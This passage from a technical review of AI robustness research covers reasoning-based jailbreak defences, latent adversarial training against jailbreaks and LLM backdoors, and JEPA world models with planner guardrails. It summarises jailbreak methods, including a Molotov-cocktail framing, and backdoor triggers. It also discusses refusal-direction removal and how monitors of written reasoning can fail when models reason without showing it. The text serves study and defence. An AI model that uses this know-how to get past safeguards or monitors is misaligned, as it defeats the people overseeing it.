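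### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could help with unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a model may recognise a disguised request while working out what it means. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, developers teach a model the text of its safety rules and train it to reason about them before answering. A written rule can apply to requests that resemble none of the training examples.

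In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning helps models resist attacks. They let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more computation on each answer, without additional training against the attacks. Most of the attacks succeeded less often as reasoning increased, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. This is good evidence that a model can resist some attacks it never trained on. Important exceptions included harmful requests where it was unclear how the rules applied, since more reasoning doesn't help much when the model can justify either complying or refusing.

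The evidence from deployed systems is less clear. UK AISI lists deliberative alignment among the measures behind recent progress, but companies introduced it alongside classifiers and faster repairs, so its contribution is unknown. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons before it answers, but FAR.AI still found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for it. So the ability to reason doesn't make a model secure unless its developer also trains it to apply that ability to safety.

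Written reasoning can also help a separate monitor. Timm and colleagues recommend that companies check it for signs that a model is about to comply with a dangerous request, since the final answer may be in a code or language that a filter can't read. But this works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is working on monitors that read a model's internal activations instead.

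## Does perturbing internal representations reach failures that input search misses?

Red teams and automated searches can find only the jailbreaks they are able to construct. Latent adversarial training instead alters the representation that an ordinary prompt or image produces inside the network, and trains the network to respond correctly anyway. Researchers hope this will expose failures whose triggers nobody has found.

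### Moving the search inside the network

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide a network into early layers f, which turn an input x into a representation f(x), and later layers g, which turn the representation into an answer. A training step goes as follows:

1. Run the early layers on an ordinary training example to get f(x).
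2. Use projected gradient descent to find the change δ to f(x), no larger than a limit ε, that increases the loss most.
3. If this pushes any number outside the range seen in the current batch of examples, bring it back, to lower the risk of a meaningless representation.
4. Run the later layers on f(x) + δ and adjust the network's weights to make the right answer y more likely.

In this notation, ordinary adversarial training uses the loss on g(f(x + δ)). Latent adversarial training keeps the same min-max formula but adds δ after the early layers:

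$$\min_{w}\ \operatorname*{average}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{loss}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Perturbing internal representations makes the search much easier for language models, because representations, unlike tokens, can change gradually, but it doesn't make the space smaller. Llama 2 7B, an open model used in several of the experiments, has 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, so a 20-token prompt becomes a point with 81,920 coordinates. For images, Casper and colleagues altered a layer of about 100,000 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the picture.

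### Why one change could cover many disguises

A hypothetical chatbot's early layers give each request a single score for how dangerous it looks, and its later layers refuse anything above 0.5. A request for bomb instructions scores 0.9. Translating it into a rare language lowers the score to 0.4, and hiding it in computer code lowers it to 0.3. A developer who knows neither trick can still subtract 0.6 from the original score and train the later layers to refuse at 0.3. This training covers both disguises and any other that lowers the score by no more than 0.6.

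Real representations are far more complicated than this example, but it has some basis in practice. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction from a chat model's representations often stops the model from refusing.

In the example, the retrained chatbot would now also refuse a harmless question about cleaning products if it scored 0.35. If no real prompt could bring the bomb request's score below 0.3, training the chatbot to refuse at 0.1 would make it less useful without making it any safer.

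Many altered representations seem impossible to reach with a prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's representations to change its behaviour. It proves that a steered representation almost never exactly matches one that a prompt produces. The proof doesn't rule out a prompt that comes very close. But in the paper's experiments on three models, the closest prompts that could be reconstructed from the steered representations neither came near them nor reproduced the behaviour. A prompt could still cause the same harmful answer through a different internal state, and steering vectors aren't the same as the changes used in latent adversarial training.

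Casper and colleagues see access to these unreachable states as one advantage of the method, because an attack that isn't restricted to real inputs may find failures that a search over inputs would miss.

### Removing triggers that the training never saw

To test the method on failures a developer doesn't know about, Casper and colleagues first trained each model on data containing eight backdoors, which make a model misbehave whenever a particular trigger appears. They then trained it on clean data with latent adversarial training, adversarial training or random changes to the representation. Finally, they measured its performance on ordinary data and on the triggers. They also tested the two classifiers on attacks left out of training. Since making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, they tried many perturbation limits and compared the best trade-offs each method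 achieved.

The first model was an ImageNet classifier. Four of its triggers were patches of 64 by 64 pixels, and the other four were features that some photographs already contained. The researchers also tested it on 18 left-out attacks, which differ from the usual small pixel changes. Latent adversarial training gave the best trade-offs in every test. Measured by the area under the curve of best trade-offs, its improvement was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training on both the left-out attacks and the patches, and 1.5% greater on the natural features. These percentages compare improvements in area, so they aren't gains in accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable to the left-out attacks than before.

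The second model judged whether a text described someone being injured. Here the advantage was only 1.1% on attacks written by people and 1.0% on the backdoors. This test is also weaker evidence about input search, because the comparison method perturbed the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer) rather than searching for altered texts. Embeddings are already an internal representation, so the experiment compares perturbations at two places inside the network.

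The third experiment had mixed results. The researchers taught Llama 2 7B to produce a nonsense sentence after each of eight keywords, then tried to remove this behaviour using two collections of harmless text. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than perturbing embeddings with one collection but worse with the other, though the triggers were the same. With some settings, all three methods strengthened the backdoors. The researchers didn't test jailbreaks.

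Another weakness is how Casper and colleagues (2025) chose which layer to perturb. They tried several and kept those that performed well both on ordinary inputs and under attack. For the injury classifier, they compared layers using the same experiment that measured robustness to human-written attacks. A developer facing unknown attacks couldn't choose a layer this way.

### Aiming for a particular bad answer

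Casper's search looks for any change that makes the right answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead looked for the change that makes a chosen bad answer ỹ most likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

They then trained the model to refuse despite that change. For jailbreaks, they perturbed the embeddings and the internal representations at four layers spread through the network.

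On Llama 3 8B, attacks that use gradients to find a string of odd characters succeeded 19.7% of the time before training, 3.9% after refusal training alone, and 0.9% after refusal training with perturbed internal representations. For an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, the rates were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%. On Llama 2 7B, training with these perturbations did about as well as training on real adversarial strings, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand, including one in which a supposed student asks about the history of Molotov cocktails and how to make them.

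The backdoor experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues is the best evidence that training can fix a failure without knowing its trigger. Other researchers had given each of five models a backdoor, a secret keyword that made the model help with harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what the bad answers looked like but didn't use the keywords. Fine-tuning with DPO left the backdoors largely in place, but adding latent adversarial training greatly weakened all five. With one keyword present, a reward model scored the answers −10.1 at first, −4.3 after DPO and 2.5 after the combined method, compared with about 4.0 without the keyword.

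### Natural-looking prompts still get through

Tests by other researchers were less favourable. *MixAT* (2025) reports the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeded. For Llama 3 8B, this share was 90% without a defence, 40% for the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, and 67.5% when the *MixAT* researchers retrained the model with the public code. Their own method, which perturbs the embeddings of both plain and paraphrased requests, reduced the share to 25%.

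Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, exposed a much larger gap. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. Given a harmful answer, it writes prompts that might naturally have led to it. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on 100 requests to versions of Llama 3 8B:

| Attack | No defence | Latent adversarial training | Training on natural prompts | Natural prompts with embedding perturbations |
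|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-optimized strings | 39% | 9% | 20% | 8% |
| Rewriting by another model | 30% | 15% | 13% | 8% |
| Many random variations of the prompt | 99% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Natural prompts from the diffusion model | 98% | 94% | 23% | 32% |
| At least one attack | 100% | 94% | 88% | 36% |

Latent adversarial training stopped all the random variations but almost none of the natural prompts, so one change to a representation does not stand for every way of asking for something. Hu and colleagues explain that perturbing representations covers only the area around the training prompts, and a small set of prompts leaves most of language uncovered. When they increased the number of natural prompts per request from 1 to 16, the diffusion attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%.

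The 32% in the table isn't evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because the same diffusion model supplied both the training prompts and the attack prompts, though for different sets of requests. Robustness training also reduced compliance on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 66% for the undefended model to 44% for the latent-trained model and 46% for the model trained by Hu's full method.

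### Searching in many directions at once

Another possible explanation is that the search keeps provoking the same kind of failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that earlier methods mostly train on plain compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also produce role-play, computer code and answers in other languages. Their method needs no example of a bad answer and searches for 64 directions at once. Adding any one of them at layer 10 should cause a large shift in the representation at layer 20. That shift should be similar for all harmful requests but different from the shifts the other directions cause.

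If c₁ to c₆₄ are the average shifts, the search maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix that has them as its columns:

$$\big\|\,[c_1,\ldots,c_{64}]\,\big\|_*.$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches space along perpendicular directions. A matrix made of two shifts of length 1 has a nuclear norm of 1.41 if the shifts point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles, so maximizing the norm favors shifts that are large and point in different directions.

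The clearest benefit was against an attack that hides requests in code. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average harmfulness of Llama 3 8B's answers to it was 22.3 without a defence, 19.2 after Sheshadri's method and 8.3 after the new one. Results for Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were similar. Variety seems to matter more than the number of directions, since the 64 most dissimilar directions from a set of 512 protected Qwen about as well as the full set. But Llama's refusal rate on harmless borderline requests rose from 10% to 20% (Sheshadri's method raised it to 38%). The researchers didn't test the new method against the diffusion attack, and they concede that adding vectors to a representation covers only nearby points, while real jailbreaks probably form a more complicated shape.

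*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that latent adversarial training on 66 statements from personality tests, with no harmful requests, reduced the success rates of direct harmful requests and five jailbreak methods almost to zero. This transfer is hard to explain if latent training makes a model robust only near its training examples. Testing the same model with Hu's natural prompts would show how far the protection extends.

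### Effects on how a model represents refusal

Latent adversarial training can also create a new weakness. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2 7B's representations of harmful and harmless requests. After the training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the difference between these representations, compared with 54% in the original model. The researchers had expected the training to spread the difference over more directions and make refusal harder to remove.

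The researchers then removed each model's main refusal direction and gave each model 520 harmful requests. The latent-trained model refused 16.9% of them, the original 20.4%, and a model trained with embedding perturbations 38.1%. The difference between the latent-trained model and the original could be chance. The latent-trained model did resist better when the researchers instead used a direction taken from the original model. Only someone with access to the weights can carry out this attack, so it matters mainly for models that anyone can download.

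### Using latent attacks as a test

Changes to a model's internals can also help developers estimate what their red teams have missed, as Casper had hoped. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone training meant to remove dangerous biology knowledge. When latent attacks recovered more of this knowledge from a model, the best of five input attacks tended to recover more too, though none of the five had been used in training. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in success across 11 attacks.

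This suggests that a latent attack can indicate that a model is vulnerable to unfamiliar prompts. But the correlation may not hold for new kinds of attack. Sheshadri's training made Llama 3 resist several kinds of jailbreak, but a model with this kind of training still failed on natural prompts in Hu's tests.

### The layer, the distance and the size of the change

Latent adversarial training does widen coverage. It has weakened backdoors without their triggers and protected models against attacks left out of training. But it also brings back the difficulty of the norm ball. If the later layers gave the right answer under every change up to ε, any input x′ would be safe as long as

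$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le\varepsilon$$

for some training example x. A disguise that moves the representation further than ε has no such protection. For text the condition is stricter still, because the search alters the existing tokens and doesn't add any. The ball around a 12-token prompt therefore contains no 20-token prompts, and protection against longer rewordings has to come from generalisation.

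A developer can't just make ε very large. A person can check that an altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat, but nobody can look at an altered representation and say what the right answer is. A large enough change could turn the representation of a request for bomb instructions into that of a request for a cake recipe, and training would then teach the model to refuse cake recipes. Casper and colleagues say that the size of a latent change is hard to interpret and that they know no principled way to choose it. Chen and colleagues used a strength of 15 for Qwen and 1.5 for the other two models.

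The choice of layer matters too. Casper and colleagues got their best text results by perturbing a layer near the start of the network, while for images they perturbed one near the end. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting representations in late layers was generally ineffective for text classifiers. How the size of a perturbation is measured may matter less, since Casper and colleagues found no clear difference when they allowed larger changes to activations that normally vary more.

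Before training, developers could take known disguises for harmful requests, compute how far each moves a request's representation at every layer, and look for a layer where disguised requests stay closer to the originals than harmless requests do. If no such layer exists, any perturbation limit large enough to cover the disguises will also cause unnecessary refusals. A layer that works for known disguises might still fail for new ones. The experiments are also weak evidence about the leading chatbots of 2026, because the largest language model perturbed beyond its embeddings in these studies has 14 billion parameters.

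## How does prediction in latent space work, and what does it promise?

LeCun wants to change how networks learn representations, whereas latent adversarial training repairs a network that has already learned them. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns by predicting the representation of a missing or future part of its input, such as the next frame of a video. A planner can then use these predictions to choose actions.

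### One training step

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small JEPA that learns from recordings of simulated robots and other agents. The recordings contain video frames and the actions taken between them, with no rewards or labels. A training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder, a network with about 5 million parameters, turns the current frame o_t into a short list of numbers, z_t.
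2. The same encoder turns the next frame into z_{t+1}, which serves as the target.
3. The predictor, with about 10 million parameters, takes z_t and the action a_t and outputs a guess at the target.
4. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the target, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\big\|\,\mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{enc}(o_t),a_t)-\mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1})\,\big\|^2 .$$

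Other JEPAs hide part of a single input and predict its representation from the rest, without having to reconstruct the hidden part itself. I-JEPA hides blocks of a photograph, and V-JEPA hides the same region in a series of video frames, typically 16.

### Leaving out the leaves

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun illustrated the advantage of prediction in latent space with a car driving past trees on a windy day. Nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and a driver doesn't need to know. A network that predicts pixels still has to try to predict that motion. A JEPA's encoder can record that there are moving leaves and drop the details, which makes the predictor's task easier.

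Language models don't have this difficulty because their vocabulary is finite, so they can give a probability to every possible next token. Nobody has found a useful way to do the same for every possible next video frame. LeCun said that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years training networks to predict missing pixels without getting good representations. In the slides for a later talk, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), he stated that generative architectures don't work for images and video at all. This is too strong, since Maes and colleagues list several generative models that successfully simulate games such as Minecraft. LeCun's evidence is about how useful the learned representations are for other tasks, not how good the generated pictures look.

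*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) proved for linear models that predicting in latent space can help. Each example in the paper contains important features and irrelevant ones (noise), and the developer makes altered versions of it. A reconstruction model has to rebuild the original from an altered version, while a joint-embedding model has to give two altered versions similar representations. The parameter α measures how strongly the alterations vary the irrelevant features, and α = 1 means they vary them as much as the data does.

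In the simplest case, the alterations don't touch the important features. With unlimited data, joint embedding then discards the noise for any α above zero. Reconstruction discards it only if

$$\alpha^2>\frac{\text{variance of the strongest irrelevant feature}}{\text{variance of the weakest important feature}}-1 .$$

If the leaves vary 100 times as much as a pedestrian's position, α has to be about 10. Reconstruction keeps the features that account for most of the picture, while joint embedding keeps the features that stay the same between versions, even if they are small. When the noise is weaker than the important features, reconstruction works without these alterations and is the better choice.

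Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on photographs increasingly corrupted by ordinary blur, noise and pixelation. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, the accuracy of a reconstruction method fell by 25% on average, compared with 10.5% and 12.4% for two joint-embedding methods.

A model can eventually learn from labelled data which features are irrelevant, but the proof shows that unlabelled data can't make up for badly chosen alterations. In a JEPA trained on video, the passage of time takes the place of the alterations, so the encoder tends to drop whatever is hard to predict. But some unpredictable things matter, such as the brief flash of a warning light, which may be as hard to predict as the movement of a leaf. LeCun's slides list how to direct this kind of learning towards useful features as an unsolved problem.

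### Collapse and how to prevent it

The encoder can reduce the prediction loss to zero by giving every frame the same representation, since the predictor then only has to output that constant. Researchers call this collapse. In a partial collapse, the representations still vary, but only in a few directions.

Many JEPAs compute the targets with a second encoder that training doesn't adjust directly. After each step, its weights θ̄ move slightly towards the weights θ of the main encoder:

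$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\tau\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\theta .$$

With τ at 0.996, a typical value, they move 0.4% of the way. This often prevents collapse in practice, although identical representations for every input would still give a loss of zero. Maes and colleagues point out that the procedure doesn't in general minimise any well-defined quantity. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) listed as a disadvantage that "we don't completely understand why it works".

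A method called VICReg adds explicit penalties instead. One applies when a coordinate of the representation varies too little across a batch of examples. Another applies when two coordinates are correlated, because the encoder could otherwise avoid the first penalty by copying one varying number into every coordinate.

These penalties still allow some redundancy. Suppose the first coordinate is a standard normal variable u and the second is (u² − 1)/√2. Both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is zero, but the first completely determines the second, so all the representations lie on a single curve. LeCun acknowledges in his slides that researchers have only upper bounds on how much information a representation contains, because its coordinates may depend on each other in ways nobody has thought to check.

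SIGReg, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025 as part of a method called LeJEPA, rules out that curve. It pushes the representations towards a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Testing this directly is difficult in many dimensions, so LeWorldModel picks 1,024 random directions and projects every representation in a batch onto each of them. For each direction, a standard statistical test T measures how far the resulting numbers depart from a bell curve. The full loss is

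$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}T(\text{projections onto direction } m),$$

where M is the number of directions and λ, usually 0.1, sets the strength of the penalty. A classical theorem guarantees that a distribution with the right bell curve in every direction is normal as a whole. Collapsed representations produce a spike in every direction, and the curve in the example produces lopsided distributions in most. Maes and colleagues need to tune only λ, whereas the earlier method closest to theirs had six such settings.

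### The energy argument

LeCun connects collapse to the long-tail argument through what he calls energy. An energy function F(x, y) scores how badly two things fit together. It is zero if y is a good continuation of the video x, or a good answer to the question x, and it grows as the fit gets worse. In a JEPA, the energy is the prediction error in latent space:

$$F(x,y)=\big\|\,\mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{enc}(x))-\mathrm{enc}(y)\,\big\|^2 .$$

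Training must lower the energy of pairs that belong together and keep it high for all other pairs. Contrastive training does this by collecting wrong pairs and raising their energy. In the interview, LeCun counted the reward models used in preference-based fine-tuning as contrastive, because they learn from pairs of better and worse answers. He objects that the number of wrong examples needed becomes gigantic when the space of answers is large. If each wrong example raised the energy over a tenth of the range of every coordinate, covering the space would take ten examples in one dimension and 10²⁰⁰ in 200 dimensions.

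LeCun prefers regularisers, which limit how much of the space can have low energy, so lowering the energy in one place raises it elsewhere. He acknowledged that language models already have a version of this constraint, because their probabilities for the next token must add up to one.

Reward models give low scores to many bad answers that nobody labelled. This is evidence against the assumption, made by both the long-tail argument and the objection to contrastive training, that a model learns from an example only about its close neighbours.

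Some experimental evidence suggests that contrastive methods work less well in high dimensions. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) generated data from known hidden variables and measured how well a linear formula could recover them from the learned representation. With 2,048 variables, SIGReg and VICReg recovered over 99.9% of the variation, while InfoNCE, a standard contrastive method, recovered 73%. But InfoNCE's results didn't fall steadily with dimension, since it recovered 89% with 8 variables and almost everything with 16. The researchers attribute this to a setting they had kept fixed. SIGReg also recovered only 66% with 4,096 variables until they increased the batch size from 256 to 1,024.

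### Does preventing collapse limit which inputs fit?

For ordinary inputs, a regulariser can make false matches extremely rare. Suppose a representation has 200 coordinates and follows the normal distribution exactly. Fewer than one in 10²⁷ unrelated frames would then land within half the typical distance of the correct frame's representation. Like the guarantee from learning theory, this figure doesn't cover inputs an attacker constructs.

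The regulariser limits volume in latent space, but a small region there can correspond to an enormous set of inputs. If an encoder uses a linear formula to turn 150,528 colour values into 200 numbers, a picture can change in at least 150,328 independent directions without changing its representation. The encoder relies on this to discard the leaves. But inputs with the same representation also have the same energy, even if a person would see them as completely different things.

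Neither part of the loss depends on how the encoder represents inputs that are missing from the training data. A good encoder could be changed to represent any picture with a certain pattern of static in one corner as an empty road. If no training picture contains the pattern, the prediction loss and the SIGReg penalty would stay the same.

SIGReg doesn't limit how abruptly the representation changes between nearby inputs either. Klindt and colleagues describe a map that rotates each point in a two-dimensional normal distribution around the centre, by an angle that grows with the point's distance from the centre. The distribution stays exactly normal, so SIGReg can't detect the twist. If the angle grew a thousand times as fast as in their example, moving a point outwards by 0.001 would swing it halfway round the centre. The prediction loss would penalise such an encoder for giving successive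 frames very different representations, but only for changes that occur between training frames. These don't include an attacker's tiny adjustments to every pixel.

Preventing collapse doesn't stop unsuitable inputs from sharing a representation with suitable ones. LeCun's slides list minimising the low-energy volume as an open problem. Developers could limit how sharply the encoder's output changes with its input, or train the encoder on adversarial examples, but that would bring back the robustness training that the energy argument was meant to make unnecessary.

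### Planning with guardrails

Once a JEPA can predict the effect of an action, a planner can use it to look for actions that lead to a goal. LeWorldModel's planner works like this:

1. Encode the current frame and a picture of the goal.
2. Generate many random sequences of actions.
3. For each sequence, apply the predictor repeatedly to get the representation of the final state.
4. Score the sequence by the squared distance between that representation and the goal's.
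5. Generate new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeat until the scores stop improving.
6. Carry out the first few actions, look at the new frame and plan again.

Frequent replanning is necessary because each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate over a long plan.

LeCun would add guardrail costs, which penalise dangerous states anywhere along the predicted path. If s₁ to s_T are the predicted states, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

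$$C_{\text{task}}(s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k}G_k(s_t),$$

where each G_k is a guardrail, such as a cost for moving a robot's arm too close to a person. The guardrails are immutable, meaning that neither training nor a user's request can change them. For long tasks, LeCun envisages several levels of planning, such as getting from New York to Paris, then to the airport, then out of the chair, with guardrails at every level. He said in the interview that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the necessary levels.

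LeCun describes such systems as safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". A fine-tuned chatbot answers without running a reward model, whereas a planner scores every plan it considers, even in a situation nobody anticipated. This is an advantage because a rule about distance from people, for example, doesn't need a separate training example for every room and task.

The guarantee covers only the planner's predictions. It holds in the real world if the cost function is correct, the world model is accurate and the encoder represents the current state accurately. In the interview, LeCun said a planner can be wrong because its objective doesn't capture what people want or because its world model is inaccurate.

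A correct cost function is easiest to write for physical quantities such as speed and distance. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so a chatbot's guardrail would probably have to be learned from human judgements, as a reward model is. LeCun proposes that a chatbot search for the representation of an answer that minimises a learned cost function, then turn it into text. When he described this plan, he set aside the question of how to train that function. It could wrongly score unfamiliar answers as good, and the search would favour those answers.

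If a guardrail is one term in a sum, the other terms can also outweigh it. If a plan reduces the task cost by 10 and adds a guardrail cost of 8, the planner will choose it. To prevent this, the guardrail has to be a strict limit or have a cost too large for any task to outweigh.

Searching through many plans makes errors in the world model more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 plans would all break a safety limit by 3 units, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Each plan has a 0.13% chance of looking safe, but there is a 74% chance that at least one does. If such a plan also scores well on the task, the planner will pick it. LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate models and preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space among the unsolved problems.

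If the encoder represents a street with a pedestrian as an empty street, the world model will accurately predict the future of an empty street, and even a perfectly written guardrail won't penalize driving straight ahead. Adversarial examples cause errors of this kind, so a system with guardrails still needs a robust encoder.

### When the latent space matches the world

Klindt and colleagues studied when an encoder's report of the world is accurate. They assume that the world has N hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and that an unknown process turns their values z into a picture g(z). The encoder then turns the picture into a representation h(z). Training makes the representations of successive pictures as similar as possible while keeping their overall distribution normal. The researchers proved that if the hidden variables are themselves independent and normally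 distributed, and each keeps a correlation of ρ from one picture to the next, the best possible encoder gives

$$h(z)=Qz,$$

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The proof, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean, splits each coordinate of the representation into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ between successive pictures. With ρ at 0.9, that is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.73 for the cubic. Any bend in the representation therefore makes successive pictures less similar and raises the loss.

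The result needs the variables to be independent, to have the same distribution at every moment, and to change by a predictable amount plus independent noise. Among worlds of this kind, Klindt and colleagues proved that only normally distributed variables guarantee linear recovery. Small departures from perfect training do limited damage, but the damage grows when the world changes slowly. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ, the bound on the recovery error is at least

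$$\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

With ρ at 0.99, this is about 50 times δ.

The condition on the data mattered in an experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm. When the researchers drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, a linear formula recovered 95% of their variation from the encoder's output. They then used recordings of the arm pursuing goals, which break several of the assumptions. With pictures eight frames apart, the formula recovered 80% for one joint and 78% for the other. With consecutive frames, it recovered 71% for the first joint and nothing for the second. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data through near-random exploration, which is easy in a simulator but not feasible for a car on a motorway.

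Even under ideal conditions, the theorem covers only pictures that the world can produce. An adversarial picture may not correspond to any values of the hidden variables, so an encoder could recover the joint angles perfectly from every real picture and still be wrong about an altered one.

### Coordinates without names

The rotation Q also remains unknown. Klindt and colleagues proved that planning in the learned space still gives the same plans as planning with the true variables if the costs don't change under rotation. One such cost is the distance between a state and a goal when both come from the encoder.

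Many guardrails give different results when the learned space is rotated. Suppose a robot's first joint angle must stay below 1.5, and the learned space is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the true joint angles. A state with true angles (2, 0) becomes (1.41, 1.41). A guardrail that limits the first learned coordinate to 1.5 would accept this state, even though the first joint is actually at 2. Developers can find the direction that corresponds to the first joint by comparing representations with measured joint angles. This is fairly easy if the representation is correct and linear, but the guardrail then depends on those measurements and on how well they represent later situations.

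JEPAs without SIGReg leave even more freedom in the representation. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model's prediction error is zero, it stays zero after any invertible linear change to the representation, provided the predictor is changed to match. Such a change can stretch the space as well as rotate it, which matters to a planner because stretching can change which of two states is closer to the goal. In practice, the freedom is limited. In the paper's experiments, models trained separately on different views of the same scenes had representations related by an approximately linear map, so a classifier trained on one model could work on the other after a simple conversion.

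Researchers are trying to remove the remaining ambiguity. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a regulariser for recovering each variable separately. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that a JEPA that takes actions into account can recover each variable separately under certain assumptions about how actions affect the world. If these methods work on real data, developers could attach a guardrail to a single coordinate that corresponds to one physical quantity.

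### Why language is a difficult case

A JEPA's predictor normally outputs a single point, even when several outcomes are possible. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) argues that this suits language badly. Under a squared-error loss, the best single guess is the average of the possible targets. If a missing word could equally well be "hot" or "cold", and their representations are +1 and −1, the best prediction is 0, which represents neither word. The loss then stays at 1 unless the encoder moves the two words closer together, which erases the difference between them. The possibilities for a hidden patch of a photograph usually vary less, because the surrounding pixels constrain it.

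To test this, Dinh and Vo trained similar JEPAs on 100,000 photographs and 100,000 sentences, using slowly updated target encoders. The photograph model trained stably. The text model learned little about how the context relates to the missing words, and its representations later collapsed. They then trained a text JEPA and several other models on 3 million sentences and compared the results:

| Test | Text JEPA | BERT, which predicts missing words | Random guessing |
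|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 50.0% | 81.9% | 50% |
| Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | 33.3% | 59.7% | 33% |

They didn't test SIGReg, but they argue that it would prevent the collapse and still leave the text unpredictable, since it controls only the total variation of the representations. That total is the sum of the variation that the context predicts and the variation it doesn't. But a JEPA also minimises its prediction error, which depends on the unpredictable part. If SIGReg keeps the total fixed, reducing the unpredictable part must increase the predictable part. Combining the two objectives could therefore favour properties that the context predicts, such as a passage's topic. Whether these would be enough for a useful language model remains untested.

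Averages can also mislead a planner. If an oncoming cyclist may swerve left or right, the average prediction may place the cyclist in the middle, and a guardrail would treat both sides as clear. LeCun's full design includes an extra variable that lets the predictor produce several possible futures, so the planner can prepare for the worst of them. His slides list JEPAs with such variables among the unsolved problems.

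Latent prediction has helped language models when added to ordinary training. Dinh and Vo cite an experiment by Hai Huang, LeCun and Balestriero on turning descriptions into search patterns. Accuracy was 57.3% with token prediction alone, 70.4% with token prediction and a JEPA loss, and zero with the JEPA loss alone. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows that one representation can in principle be used to predict both the next token and the next representation. It also shows that if the representation collapses, the latent error falls to zero while the token predictions become no better than guessing from general word frequencies. A low latent error therefore does not show that a language model has learned anything, and developers still have to check its word predictions.

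## Do latent predictive models fail less in practice?

JEPA encoders handle noise and missing parts of an image better than most alternatives. But tiny deliberate changes to an image can make planners built on these encoders fail, and so can the planners' own search.

### Noise, snow and missing patches

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, compared video encoders of about 300 million parameters each. The V-JEPA models predict the representations of hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAEv2 reconstructs the hidden pixels. VideoPrism combines contrastive training on captioned videos with predicting hidden parts. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained an identical small classifier on top of each to recognise actions. They corrupted the test clips in six ways, including snow, blur and noise, or hid parts of them with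 a moving grey square, frozen frames or blanked-out patches. The table gives the results for kitchen videos.

| Encoder | Accuracy on clean clips | Share of it kept under corruption | Share kept when parts are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 87% | 91% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | 86% | 84% |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3% | 87% | 77% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | 81% | 76% |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | 66% | 65% |

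The V-JEPA models were the most accurate on corrupted clips, but mainly because they were the most accurate on clean ones. Corruption lowered accuracy by between 8 and 12 percentage points for all five encoders, and by about 10 for both V-JEPA 2.1 and VideoMAEv2.

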